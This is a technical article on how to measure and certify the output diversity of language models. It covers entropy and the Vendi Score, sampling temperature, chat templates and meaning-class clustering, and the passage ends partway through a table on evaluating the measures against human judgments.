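# Measuring the output diversity of language models: sampling, internal features and divergence from a reference model

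## What output diversity is and what it means to certify it

A language model's output diversity is how much its replies vary when it gets the same prompt many times. Replies can vary because the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the reply ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. Each prompt therefore has a probability distribution over replies. A single reply is only one draw from that distribution, so measuring diversity requires finding out what the rest of it looks like.

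The prompt "Write a metaphor about time" has no single right answer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 50 replies to it from each of 15 models and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies, followed by a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). (The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 replies gave several metaphors.) Fire, currency and trains came next, and 23 comparisons appeared in fewer than seven replies each. Someone who had read only two or three of the replies would most likely have seen the river and not known that the rare comparisons existed.

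The prompt was already well known from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave it to 25 models, 50 times each, and described the replies as two clusters, one of rivers and one of weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues then labelled 2,150 replies from 43 models, shared by the original team, and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Both teams find one dominant idea but disagree about the less common ones. This matters in practice because a different prompt may bring out alternatives that already exist at low probability, but if they are missing, someone has to change the model.

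### Policies, base models and reference models

Output diversity is a property of a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a language model together with its sampling settings. The settings matter because the same network gives more or less varied replies depending on, for example, the temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. A policy defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and π(y | x) is the probability that policy π gives output y to prompt x.

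Most policies in daily use began as a *base model*, a network trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant or a reasoner through *post-training*: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then training on preferences between replies, and often reinforcement learning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) prints replies to a near-identical prompt about time from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, two model families, after successive stages of post-training. Ten of those replies, four of them from models with supervised fine-tuning alone, compare time to a river. One reply per model is weak evidence about a distribution, but ten replies with the same comparison would be surprising if the distributions were wide. A large fall in diversity after training is called *diversity collapse*, or mode collapse. Identifying a fall requires a *reference model* to compare the policy with, usually the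 base model from which its training started.

### Entropy, effective number, richness and coverage

To count ideas, we first need a rule for deciding which texts express the same one. A *meaning class* is a group of outputs that count as the same answer, whatever their wording. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Under that rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names belong to the same class. The probability pᵢ of class i is the sum of π(y | x) over all outputs y in that class.

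*Entropy* is the average of minus the log probability of an outcome:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when a single class has all the probability. Over n classes, it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all classes are equally likely (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025, *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*).

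Entropy in nats is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into the *effective number*, exp(H), which is the number of equally likely classes that would give the same entropy. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) argues for this conversion because entropy itself measures uncertainty, while its exponential gives a number of types. For the time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues report an effective number of 6.23 over all the comparisons in the pool, and 1.86 over only the 617 replies that committed to one metaphor. The second figure is close to two, but it doesn't support the two-cluster description, because the river has 85.1% of those replies and there is no second large class.

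*Richness* is the number of distinct meaning classes a policy can produce, however rare. *Coverage of the valid answers* is the share of acceptable answers that the policy gives, so measuring it requires an outside list of those answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models 100 times to write about a famous physicist, and the models named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein.

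These quantities can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose that three invented policies answer the prompt "Name one Spanish-speaking country" and that 20 answers are correct. Policy A answers Spain, Mexico, Argentina or Colombia, each with probability 25%. Policy B answers Mexico 90.5% of the time and each of the other 19 correct countries 0.5% of the time. Policy C answers Spain, Mexico, Brazil, Portugal or Italy, each with probability 20%.

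| Policy | Entropy (nats) | Effective number | Richness | Coverage of the valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 4.0 | 4 | 20% |
| B | 0.59 | 1.8 | 20 | 100% |
| C | 1.61 | 5.0 | 5 | 10% |

B ranks first on richness and coverage and last on entropy. C has the highest entropy, and its answer is wrong three times in five. Someone who asks ten times will see, on average, 3.8 different countries from A and 1.9 from B, even though B can produce five times as many as A.

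The right measure depends on the purpose. The effective number is closer to what ordinary users see, while richness is closer to what a patient search could find. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the two as accessible diversity, which appears under ordinary prompting, and latent diversity, which they uncover by repeatedly asking for answers not already given. In their tests, the ratio of accessible to latent diversity fell as low as 0.01.

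None of the four quantities depends on how different the classes are from each other. A policy that compares time to a river, a stream and a tide can score the same as one that compares it to a river, a thief and a candle. Estève and colleagues call this difference between classes disparity, and distinguish it from variety (how many classes there are) and balance (how evenly the probability is spread over them). Richness measures only variety, while entropy combines variety and balance. Naming the quantity is useful because the field has no settled vocabulary. The survey found more than 100 names for measures in 188 papers that quantify diversity.

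### Within a prompt, across prompts, inside a reply

*Within-prompt diversity* is the spread of many outputs for one prompt, usually averaged over a set of prompts. *Across-prompt diversity* is the spread of outputs collected from many prompts, one per prompt. A policy that always compares time to a river, love to a fire and hope to a candle has no within-prompt diversity but a good deal of across-prompt diversity. A policy that uses the river for every topic has neither. When diversity is measured as entropy over a shared set of classes, the entropy of the pooled outputs is at least the average within-prompt entropy, and the difference is the mutual information between prompt and class. Varied outputs across different prompts are therefore weak evidence that a policy gives varied outputs for any one prompt.

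Pooling over models calls for the same caution. The effective number of 6.23 is for a mixture of 15 policies, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace the tail largely to five models that answer with menus. They did not test whether every model has its own tail. Jiang and colleagues also distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models.

The menus complicate this further because they contain variety within a single reply. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes this from variety across replies and observes that current models tend to favour variety within replies over variety across them. For example, a policy that lists the same five metaphors every time gives every user the same five ideas.

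Outputs can also differ in wording but not in meaning. Among the river replies in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, one river carves canyons in the soul and another keeps showing new bends. A count of distinct words would rate the replies as fairly diverse, but a count of meaning classes would give one. Which differences should count as meaningful depends on the task, and *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) defines them for eight kinds of task. If the prompt asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, no difference is meaningful. If it asks for the number of divisors of 196, a different solution strategy is meaningful, but the answer has to stay the same. For a riddle, the meaningful differences are in creative elements, and for advice, they are in the views expressed.

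### When variation is wanted

Dhingra argues that whether variation is a merit or a fault depends on the task and its aim, and sorts tasks into four contexts. In the epistemic context the aim is to be right, so a model that gives several different answers to "What is the capital of France?" is making errors. In the interactional context, which includes brainstorming and creative writing, users want variety, so sameness is a fault. The societal context concerns the representation of groups, cultures and values, where uniform output erases minorities or reduces them to stereotypes. In the safety context the goal is again uniformity, so a model should refuse a request for weapon instructions however the user rephrases it.

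One prompt can fall under several contexts at once. Dhingra's example is a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts and dosage limits should be the same every time, but the range of treatments offered should be broad. A single entropy for the whole reply would mix these two kinds of variation, so a useful measurement here needs at least two sets of meaning classes, one for treatments, where entropy should be high, and one for doses, where it should be low.

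The framework is most open to dispute in its treatment of reasoning. Dhingra places reasoning in the epistemic context and holds that reliable behaviour avoids divergence in the reasoning process, although code may differ in form if it produces the same result. Kirsten and colleagues asked models ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many primes and got only Euclid's, although at least 200 are known. They count this as a loss because a student could learn other techniques from other proofs. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Dhingra is worried about routes that end in wrong or inconsistent results, and Kirsten and colleagues count only valid answers. It makes sense to check validity first and then measure diversity among the valid answers, which would also have caught policy C.

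### Three families of method

Methods in the first family draw repeated samples and need only outputs, so anyone who can prompt a model can use them. In *NoveltyBench*, a typical case, Zhang and colleagues drew ten independent replies to prompts such as "Tell me a riddle", sorted them into meaning classes with a trained classifier, and counted the classes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 2.88 classes in ten replies. If the provider also returns token probabilities, an investigator can use those instead of counts to estimate the entropy over texts.

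Methods in the second family use the model's internal activations, which requires access to the weights or to a developer's own tools. The activations that a model computes at one token and one layer form a vector called the *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from hidden states. An investigator might train one to predict how varied the replies to a prompt will be before the model has written any. In practice, the training labels come from sampled replies.

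The third family computes how far a policy has moved from a reference model, and it needs the probabilities that both models assign to the same texts. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, the average, over outputs of one model, of the log ratio of its probability to the other model's:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the reference model and the sum runs over outputs y. Estève and colleagues class measures of this kind as relative, meaning that the measures compare a distribution with a reference instead of measuring its spread. A value of zero means the two distributions are identical and therefore equally diverse. A large value does not show whether the policy has become narrower or broader.

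### Lower bounds and upper bounds

To *certify* diversity is to establish a bound on it that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. For example, "at least three meaning classes, with 95% confidence, if the draws are independent and the sorting into classes is correct" is a certified lower bound, whereas "about four ideas" is an estimate. Showing that a model is varied enough requires a lower bound, while showing that it has collapsed, or that it never produces certain outputs, requires an upper bound. One can be much harder to establish than the other.

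The gap between certifying a lower bound and certifying an upper bound is widest for richness. A lower bound is easy, since observing three classes shows that there are at least three. For the upper bound, compare a policy that always gives the same answer with one that gives it 99% of the time and spreads the last 1% evenly over a million other answers. A hundred samples from the second policy will all be the main answer with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and in that case the sample can't be used to distinguish the two policies. Yet their richness is 1 and 1,000,001. Their effective numbers are 1 and 1.2, because the tail adds a million answers but barely changes the entropy. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives the general rule that N samples miss an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time.

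Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the number of species. *Estimating the number of classes* (2007) concludes that confidence intervals for the total number of classes must be one-sided without assumptions about how common the classes are. According to *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016), the upper bound is infinite unless one assumes that no species is rarer than some fixed level, and preliminary results with that assumption gave bounds too large to be useful.

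Samples may not even be enough to rank two communities by their number of species. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) describes two communities, one with 20 times fewer species than the other but 15 times more species with a relative abundance above one in a million. An estimate from samples depends on the more common species, so it ranks the two in the wrong order.

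For the entropy of whole texts, the lower bound is the hard one to certify. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on lower bounds that hold for every possible distribution and use only how often outcomes repeat among N samples. With high probability, such a bound is no larger than ln(2kN²), where the constant k sets that probability. With 1,000 samples and k = 20, the limit is 17.5 nats, an effective number of 40 million. That is high enough for metaphors about time but far too low for whole texts. A 200-token reply with an average entropy of one nat per token has 200 nats in total, and certifying that much from repeats would take more than 10⁴² samples.

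An upper bound on the same entropy is much easier to get. Averaging the negative log probability that any second model q assigns to the policy's outputs estimates the cross-entropy, which is never below the policy's entropy. McAllester and Stratos show that ordinary sample sizes can estimate the cross-entropy usefully even when it is large. The ceiling on lower bounds applies to methods that only count repeats. An investigator who can read the policy's own token probabilities can average their negative logarithms directly, without needing any text to repeat.

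## Choosing prompts and sampling settings

It is best to fix the sampling settings before drawing any samples, because they are part of the policy and someone who tries several settings but reports only one can get almost any result they want.

### Temperature and truncation

Sampling at temperature T replaces the probability p(v) of each possible next token v with

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

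where the sum runs over all tokens u. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the probabilities and temperatures above 1 flatten them. Many sampling programs then apply *top-p truncation*. They keep the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold such as 0.9, discard all the others, and rescale what is left so that it adds up to 1.

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and only four words can come next. The table shows how the settings change the probabilities of those words, using invented numbers.

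| Settings | River | Thief | Weaver | Candle | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 80% | 12% | 5% | 3% | 1.99 |
| T = 1.5, no truncation | 64.4% | 18.2% | 10.1% | 7.2% | 2.76 |
| T = 0.6, no truncation | 94.7% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.28 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 87.0% | 13.0% | 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 95.9% | 4.1% | 0 | 0 | 1.19 |

Temperature changes the effective number but leaves all four words possible, whereas truncation makes some of them impossible. Under the settings in the last row, a million samples would never contain "weaver", but this would not be evidence that the model itself lacks the word. A result therefore holds only for the stated settings, and an effective number has to be measured again if they change. However, a certified lower bound on richness remains valid when truncation is removed, because any reply that a truncated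 policy can give is also possible without truncation.

The same probability threshold keeps very different shares of the vocabulary in different tasks. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) estimated what share of the vocabulary a strong model needs to reach a given total probability. For programming problems, the share was 0.08% at a threshold of 0.95 and 8.08% at 0.99. For stories, it was 7.8% and 24.9%.

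Raising the temperature always raises the entropy of the next token, but the added variety may be worthless. At most points in a text, only a few tokens are acceptable, and the model gives the rest a tiny probability that rises with temperature. The risk of including a bad token also grows with the length of the reply. If the chance of a bad token rises from 0.1% to 1% per step, the chance that a 200-token reply contains none falls from 82% to 13%.

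Verine and colleagues tested this on competitive programming problems with Llama 3.1 models at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They measured coverage as the gain in solved problems between one attempt and a hundred. Lowering the temperature reduced coverage, while raising it improved coverage little or not at all before coverage fell. This measure is rough, since it also shrinks when first attempts get better. But they found a similar pattern in an artificial multiplication task where they knew the target distribution exactly. As the temperature increased, coverage rose at first, then dropped to zero. Testing a few temperatures, with a validity check at each, is therefore more informative than testing one high temperature.

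### Chat template, system prompt and length limit

A *chat template* is the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. It contains role names, special tokens that mark the turns, and sometimes a *system prompt*, which is a general instruction from the developer. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without the template, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For six tasks, they used embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content) to measure the average distance in meaning between ten replies to the same prompt. For three other tasks, they drew 1,024 replies and calculated the entropy of the topics, places or titles.

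The bare instruction gave more diversity in 41 of the 45 pairings of model and task. For Llama 3 8B, it doubled the average distance between completions of a short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. Requests for random news produced overwhelmingly science stories with the template, while the bare instruction also produced stories about sport, health and politics. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it.

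When Yun and colleagues replaced the template's special tokens with meaningless strings, diversity rose only modestly. With plain "user" and "assistant" labels, it was still well below that of the bare instruction, so the dialogue layout itself seems to narrow the replies. But when they removed the template from the prompts of a Llama 3.2 3B model they had fine-tuned with it, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31% to 16%. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from replies that don't do what the prompt asked.

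Explicitly asking for variety has unpredictable effects. In the same experiments, telling a templated model to be creative raised the entropy of its travel recommendations from 2.10 to 3.51 but lowered that of its book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95. The system prompt also needs recording, because the template may add one unnoticed. The Qwen template included a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant and the Llama template did not, so removing the template also removed that sentence for Qwen.

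Small differences in how a request is given to the model can affect the diversity of its output. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares a "prompt" and a "system" version of a request for all the answers to a question. With up to 50 answers allowed, Llama 8B covered 88.6% of the valid answers with the "prompt" version and 72.0% with the "system" version. The versions may differ in wording as well as position, so the gap can't be attributed to the system prompt alone.

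The length limit determines how much of each reply is measured. With a limit of 100 tokens, two stories that diverge only in their second paragraph look the same. With a long limit, base models often finish an answer and carry on with unrelated text, which inflates the diversity score. With reasoning models, a short limit can end a reply before it reaches an answer. Discarding these replies would bias the sample towards answers that take little reasoning.

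### Matched settings or recommended ones

Prompts and sampling settings are hardest to choose when one of the models is a base model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares training stages of OLMo 2 at temperature 1.0 without truncation, using raw prompts for the base model and chat templates for the others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for every Olmo 3 model, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0.

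Matched settings are suited to studying how training changed the distribution, and recommended settings to studying what users of each model get. Matched settings can still hide differences between models. At a temperature near zero, each model gives nearly the same reply every time, so a large difference in diversity can disappear. Truncation can also remove the rare replies that only the base model gave. The best default for studying training is temperature 1 without truncation, because this samples from the model's own probabilities. A second measurement at the recommended settings covers ordinary use.

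Neither using nor omitting the chat template is neutral, because a base model may never have seen it and a post-trained model without it is working outside the format it learned. If only the post-trained model gets the template, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of format, which Yun and colleagues found to be large. Running both models with and without the template takes twice as many runs, but it shows how much of the difference remains when the format is the same.

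### Reasoning traces and the language of thought

A reasoning model writes a trace t before its final answer a, and an investigator has to decide which of them to measure. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could lead to it:

π(a | x) = Σ π(t | x) π(a | x, t)

The entropies are related by H(t, a) = H(a) + H(t | a), so the entropy of the whole output is never below that of the answers. It can be much higher, since a model may reach the same answer through many differently worded traces. Diversity should be measured over answers to assess what users receive, and over traces to assess whether a model tries different methods. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, removed the traces and scored only the answers. Each sample also needs a new trace, because drawing many answers after one trace measures only π(a | x, t), which may be much narrower than π(a | x).

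The language a model reasons in can affect its answers even when they are all in English. Xu and Zhang tested this in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (January 2026), using 15 languages and four reasoning models. They began each reasoning trace with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, and inserted an English sentence before the final answer so that the model would answer in English. They drew 15 replies to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts at temperature 0.6, and a classifier grouped the answers into classes by meaning. The table shows their scores converted to the average number of classes among 15 replies. In the last column, each of the 15 replies came from a reasoning trace in a different language.

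| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages | Best other language | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

Hebrew gave the most classes for all three Qwen models. Mixing languages did about as well as the best single language, a strong result because the best language was picked after seeing the scores. However, some gain from mixing is expected, as with any pooled sample. For Qwen3-8B, mixed languages at temperature 1.0 matched English at 2.0.

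The effect depends on the prompts. On 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind*, switching Qwen3-32B from English to another language added less than 0.1 classes on average. Xu and Zhang report that quality on NoveltyBench fell by only one to two points out of 100 on average, but their judge scored relevance and fluency, not whether the content was true. Some losses were larger, such as almost seven points for the DeepSeek model when it reasoned in Hebrew.

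### Separate calls or one list

An investigator can get five jokes by asking for a joke five times or by asking once for five jokes. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these methods. Separate calls with prompt x all sample from the same distribution π(y | x). In a list, the k-th item comes from π(yₖ | x′, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁), where x′ is the request for a list, so the model can condition on its earlier items and avoid repeating them.

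On school mathematics problems, 34.7% of calculation steps were distinct when Qwen3-8B generated solutions separately, against 64.1% when it generated them as a list, with almost the same accuracy. The comparison favors lists because they contained fewer usable solutions on average (2.8 against 4.2), and smaller sets have less room for repetition. Troshin and colleagues also tried showing the model its earlier solutions in each new call and asking for another. This gave 79.8% distinct steps with 4.9 usable solutions, so set size can't explain the whole gain. With Qwen3-14B, however, the same method reduced accuracy from 94% to 73%.

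The gap can be much larger over many samples. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), 500 independently generated solution paths included only 11 distinct ones, whereas a single call asking for several produced five or ten. Asking for a list is a good way to uncover latent diversity, but it doesn't estimate how varied the replies to the original prompt are.

Asking for probabilities along with the list doesn't change this. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that these requests raised diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting. When they asked for US states, the stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a collection of training text, while direct requests kept returning California and Texas. The stated probabilities are generated text, and here they clearly did not describe how the model responds when asked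 for one state.

Generating several candidates per call also makes a sample look bigger than it is. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) counts 32 calls with four candidates each as 128 samples per prompt. That is the correct number of outputs, but only the calls are independent, so confidence intervals must be calculated with the call as the unit.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and samples

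Prompts are also a sample, usually from a much larger set of things people might ask. Suppose an investigator can make 1,600 calls, either as 100 prompts with 16 samples each or as 16 prompts with 100 samples each.

The second design can detect rarer meanings within each prompt. A meaning class with probability p appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of appearing, a class needs a probability of about 17% with 16 samples but only 3% with 100. Researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) often looked at five to ten outputs per prompt. With ten outputs, a class needs a probability of about 26% for the same chance of appearing.

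The first design is better for an average over prompts. Take the share of replies that give one particular answer, which the investigator has fixed in advance for each prompt. With m prompts and n samples each, the standard error of the average share is

SE = √(B/m + W/(mn))

where B is the variance of the true share between prompts and W is the average variance of single replies within a prompt. Both designs have mn = 1,600, so they differ only in B/m. If the true shares average 60% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, then B = 0.04 and W = 0.20.

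| Design | Standard error of the average | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts × 16 samples | 2.3 points | ±4.5 points |
| 16 prompts × 100 samples | 5.1 points | ±10 points |
| Either, wrongly treated as 1,600 independent replies | 1.2 points | ±2.4 points |

The last row shows a common mistake. Replies to one prompt resemble each other, so extra samples of that prompt provide little information about other prompts. Resampling whole prompts accounts for this. A program draws 100 prompts with replacement from the original 100, keeps all 16 replies to each, and recalculates the average. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. To compare two policies, it should resample the difference between them on each prompt, which removes the variation they share.

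This interval applies to new prompts only if the original ones were drawn at random from the kind of prompt the claim is about. If the claim concerns only the 16 prompts tested, B drops out and the second design is no worse. The interval also doesn't correct for bias. Drawing 16 samples misses rare classes on every prompt, and averaging over more prompts doesn't recover them.

A mixed design is often a better use of the sampling budget, for example 80 prompts with 10 samples each and another 8 with 100 each. The investigator should choose the 8 at random beforehand, because picking the prompts that looked least varied in the first ten samples would select some that looked that way by chance.

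## Deciding when two outputs count as different

Different rules for sorting outputs into meaning classes can give very different counts for the same outputs. Take these four invented replies to a request for a metaphor about time:

1. Time is a river.
2. Time is a river that never stops.
3. The hours flow past us like water.
4. Time is a thief.

Someone looking for ideas would probably find two in these replies, flowing water and a thief. The table compares the first reply with each of the others. The bigram distances are calculated from the words, while the embedding distances and entailment labels are plausible values made up for the example.

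| First reply compared with | Bigram distance | Embedding distance | Entailment | Same idea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river that never stops | 0.50 | 0.2 | One direction only | Yes |
| The hours flow past us like water | 1.00 | 0.2 | Neither direction | Yes |
| Time is a thief | 0.50 | 0.8 | Neither direction | No |

### Shared words

The simplest measures compare *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words. Bigram distance is one minus the share of two-word runs that two texts have in common. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share two of their four distinct bigrams, so their distance is 0.5, the same as between the two river replies. The reply about flowing hours shares no bigrams with the first, so their distance is the maximum, 1, even though they express the same idea.

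*Distinct-n* scores a whole set of outputs:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The four replies contain 18 bigrams, 13 of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.72. Longer outputs tend to score lower because common words recur. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses an adjusted version, which divides by the number of different n-grams that C random draws from V possible ones would give on average:

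EAD-n = number of different n-grams / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here C is the total number of n-grams and V is the vocabulary size raised to the power n. The adjustment barely changes the scores of small sets. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of output, it raises the score for single tokens by 0.5%, and the score for bigrams by far less. Comparing outputs of similar length is a better safeguard.

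*Self-BLEU* adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in reference texts. It scores each output against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity. Using single words and bigrams, the four replies score 1, 0.53, 0 and 0.71, for an average of 0.56. The third reply, which scores 0, again looks like the most original.

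Word overlap is still useful for finding near-copies, and sometimes the goal is to measure variety of wording. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, treat vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning as separate dimensions of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues report a word-overlap score for Olmo 3 alongside three measures of meaning, so readers can see if meaning narrows while wording stays varied.

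Word-overlap (n-gram) scores also level off before diversity is high. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), these scores were near their maximum for sets of ten replies whose diversity a language model rated at 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising across all five levels. Both kinds of measure supported the same conclusions about which generation methods were more diverse on average, but they agreed less about individual outputs.

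### Embeddings and the Vendi Score

The cosine of the angle between two embedding vectors measures how similar their texts are. The most common diversity score is the mean distance over all pairs of n outputs:

D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the vector of output i and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose that any two of the three water replies have a similarity of 0.8, and that the thief has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The mean distance is then 0.5. This number is hard to interpret, because it doesn't correspond to any number of ideas.

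Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that does. It starts with a matrix K that contains the similarity of every pair of outputs, with ones on the diagonal. The next step is to divide K by n and compute its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1 and describe how the set's variation divides among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

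For the four replies, the eigenvalues are 0.668, 0.232, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is 2.48. If the similarity were 1 between replies with the same idea and 0 between replies with different ideas, the nonzero eigenvalues would be 0.75 and 0.25 and the score would be 1.75, which is the effective number of two classes with shares of three quarters and one quarter. The Vendi Score therefore extends the effective number to outputs that are partly similar.

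The score lies between 1 and n, the number of samples. Ten samples can't score above 10, even if the policy can produce a thousand different outputs, so comparisons need sets of the same size.

Mean distance has a different weakness. It barely changes once a set is fairly diverse. For a large sample spread evenly over m unrelated ideas, it is about 1 − 1/m. Going from 10 ideas to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, whereas the Vendi Score doubles. Mean distance can also overlook duplicates. When Friedman and Dieng compared molecule generators, one ranked among the most diverse by mean distance but last by the Vendi Score. Its molecules included clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

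A broader comparison supports this criticism of mean distance. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the topics were represented or the distance between them, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The average rank correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi Score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which summarizes a graph built from the embeddings. Mean distance did worse than both, and they advise against using it. No measure responded to only one of the three properties.

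The advantage may be smaller for ten replies to one prompt than for 10,000 sentences. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five experts compared the diversity of sets of ideas. The Vendi Score matched their judgments in 87% of comparisons, and mean distance matched them in 81%.

The choice of embedding model can matter more than the choice of formula. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the Vendi Scores were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With an embedding of style, the models scored less than half as high as people, at 1.57 against 3.3. The two embeddings have different scales, so scores can only be compared within each one. Even so, someone who used only the meaning embedding would reach a different conclusion about whether the models lack variety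 than someone who used only the style embedding.

Neither formula checks quality, and random noise can score very high, as Friedman and Dieng point out.

### Sorting outputs into classes

*Two-way entailment* is one way to set a boundary between ideas, which distances don't provide. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is, and two texts that entail each other have the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced this as a way to group sampled answers. A small language model labels each ordered pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and two answers go into the same group only if both directions are labelled "entailment". In the worst case, the method compares every pair, which is 45 pairs for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred. A hand check of 300 answers to two sets of questions found accuracies of 92.7% and 95.5%. The groups can then serve as the classes in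 an entropy calculation.

Those were questions with right or wrong answers. The rule works less well for open-ended text, because any added detail breaks the entailment in one direction. "Time is a river that never stops" entails "Time is a river", but not the reverse, so applying the rule strictly would put all four replies in separate classes. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) shows the same failure for correct descriptions of heating ice that give the details in a different order, and proposes average cosine similarity instead. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the classes but forms them from distances between embeddings.

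Another option is to train a classifier on human decisions. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of replies using NoveltyBench's rule, which is based on benefit to the user. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs and tested it on the other 100. To group replies into classes, they compared each new reply with one random member of each existing class and put it in the first class that matched. If none matched, they started a new class with that reply.

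They report an accuracy of 79% and an F1 score of 0.811, which combines missed matches and false matches into one number. An appendix gives the same F1 score but an accuracy of 71.0%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* reports 88% accuracy and an F1 of 0.735 in a later check on 100 pairs from Infinity-Chat. These figures are all for single pairs, and errors add up when a program sorts a whole set.

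Suppose a classifier gets one pair in five wrong at random. On average, the procedure would report about 2 classes for ten replies that all express the same idea, and about 5.5 for ten replies that each express a different idea. Real errors can't be quite like this, since one model in NoveltyBench averaged 6.74 classes, but errors of this kind raise low counts and reduce high ones. Differences between models would then look smaller than they are.

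The most flexible method is an *LLM judge*, a language model that compares or groups outputs according to written instructions, which can define what counts as different for the task. With a suitable definition, a judge could put the three water metaphors in one group and the thief in another. But small changes in the instructions can change a judge's decisions, so this method needs checking as much as the others do.

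### Testing the measures against people

Testing a diversity measure requires sets of outputs whose diversity is known in advance. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) produced such sets in two ways. In the first, a model generated sets at different temperatures, and a good measure was expected to rise with the temperature. In the second, each person wrote five replies to a prompt, making their content as different as possible, then chose one reply and rephrased it five times. For a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, a varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

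Distinct-n had a rank correlation with temperature of 0.76 to 0.91, higher than human diversity ratings did, but it was poor at telling varied content from rephrased content. The table shows the best accuracy that a single cutoff score could achieve on 200 sets per task. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
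| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
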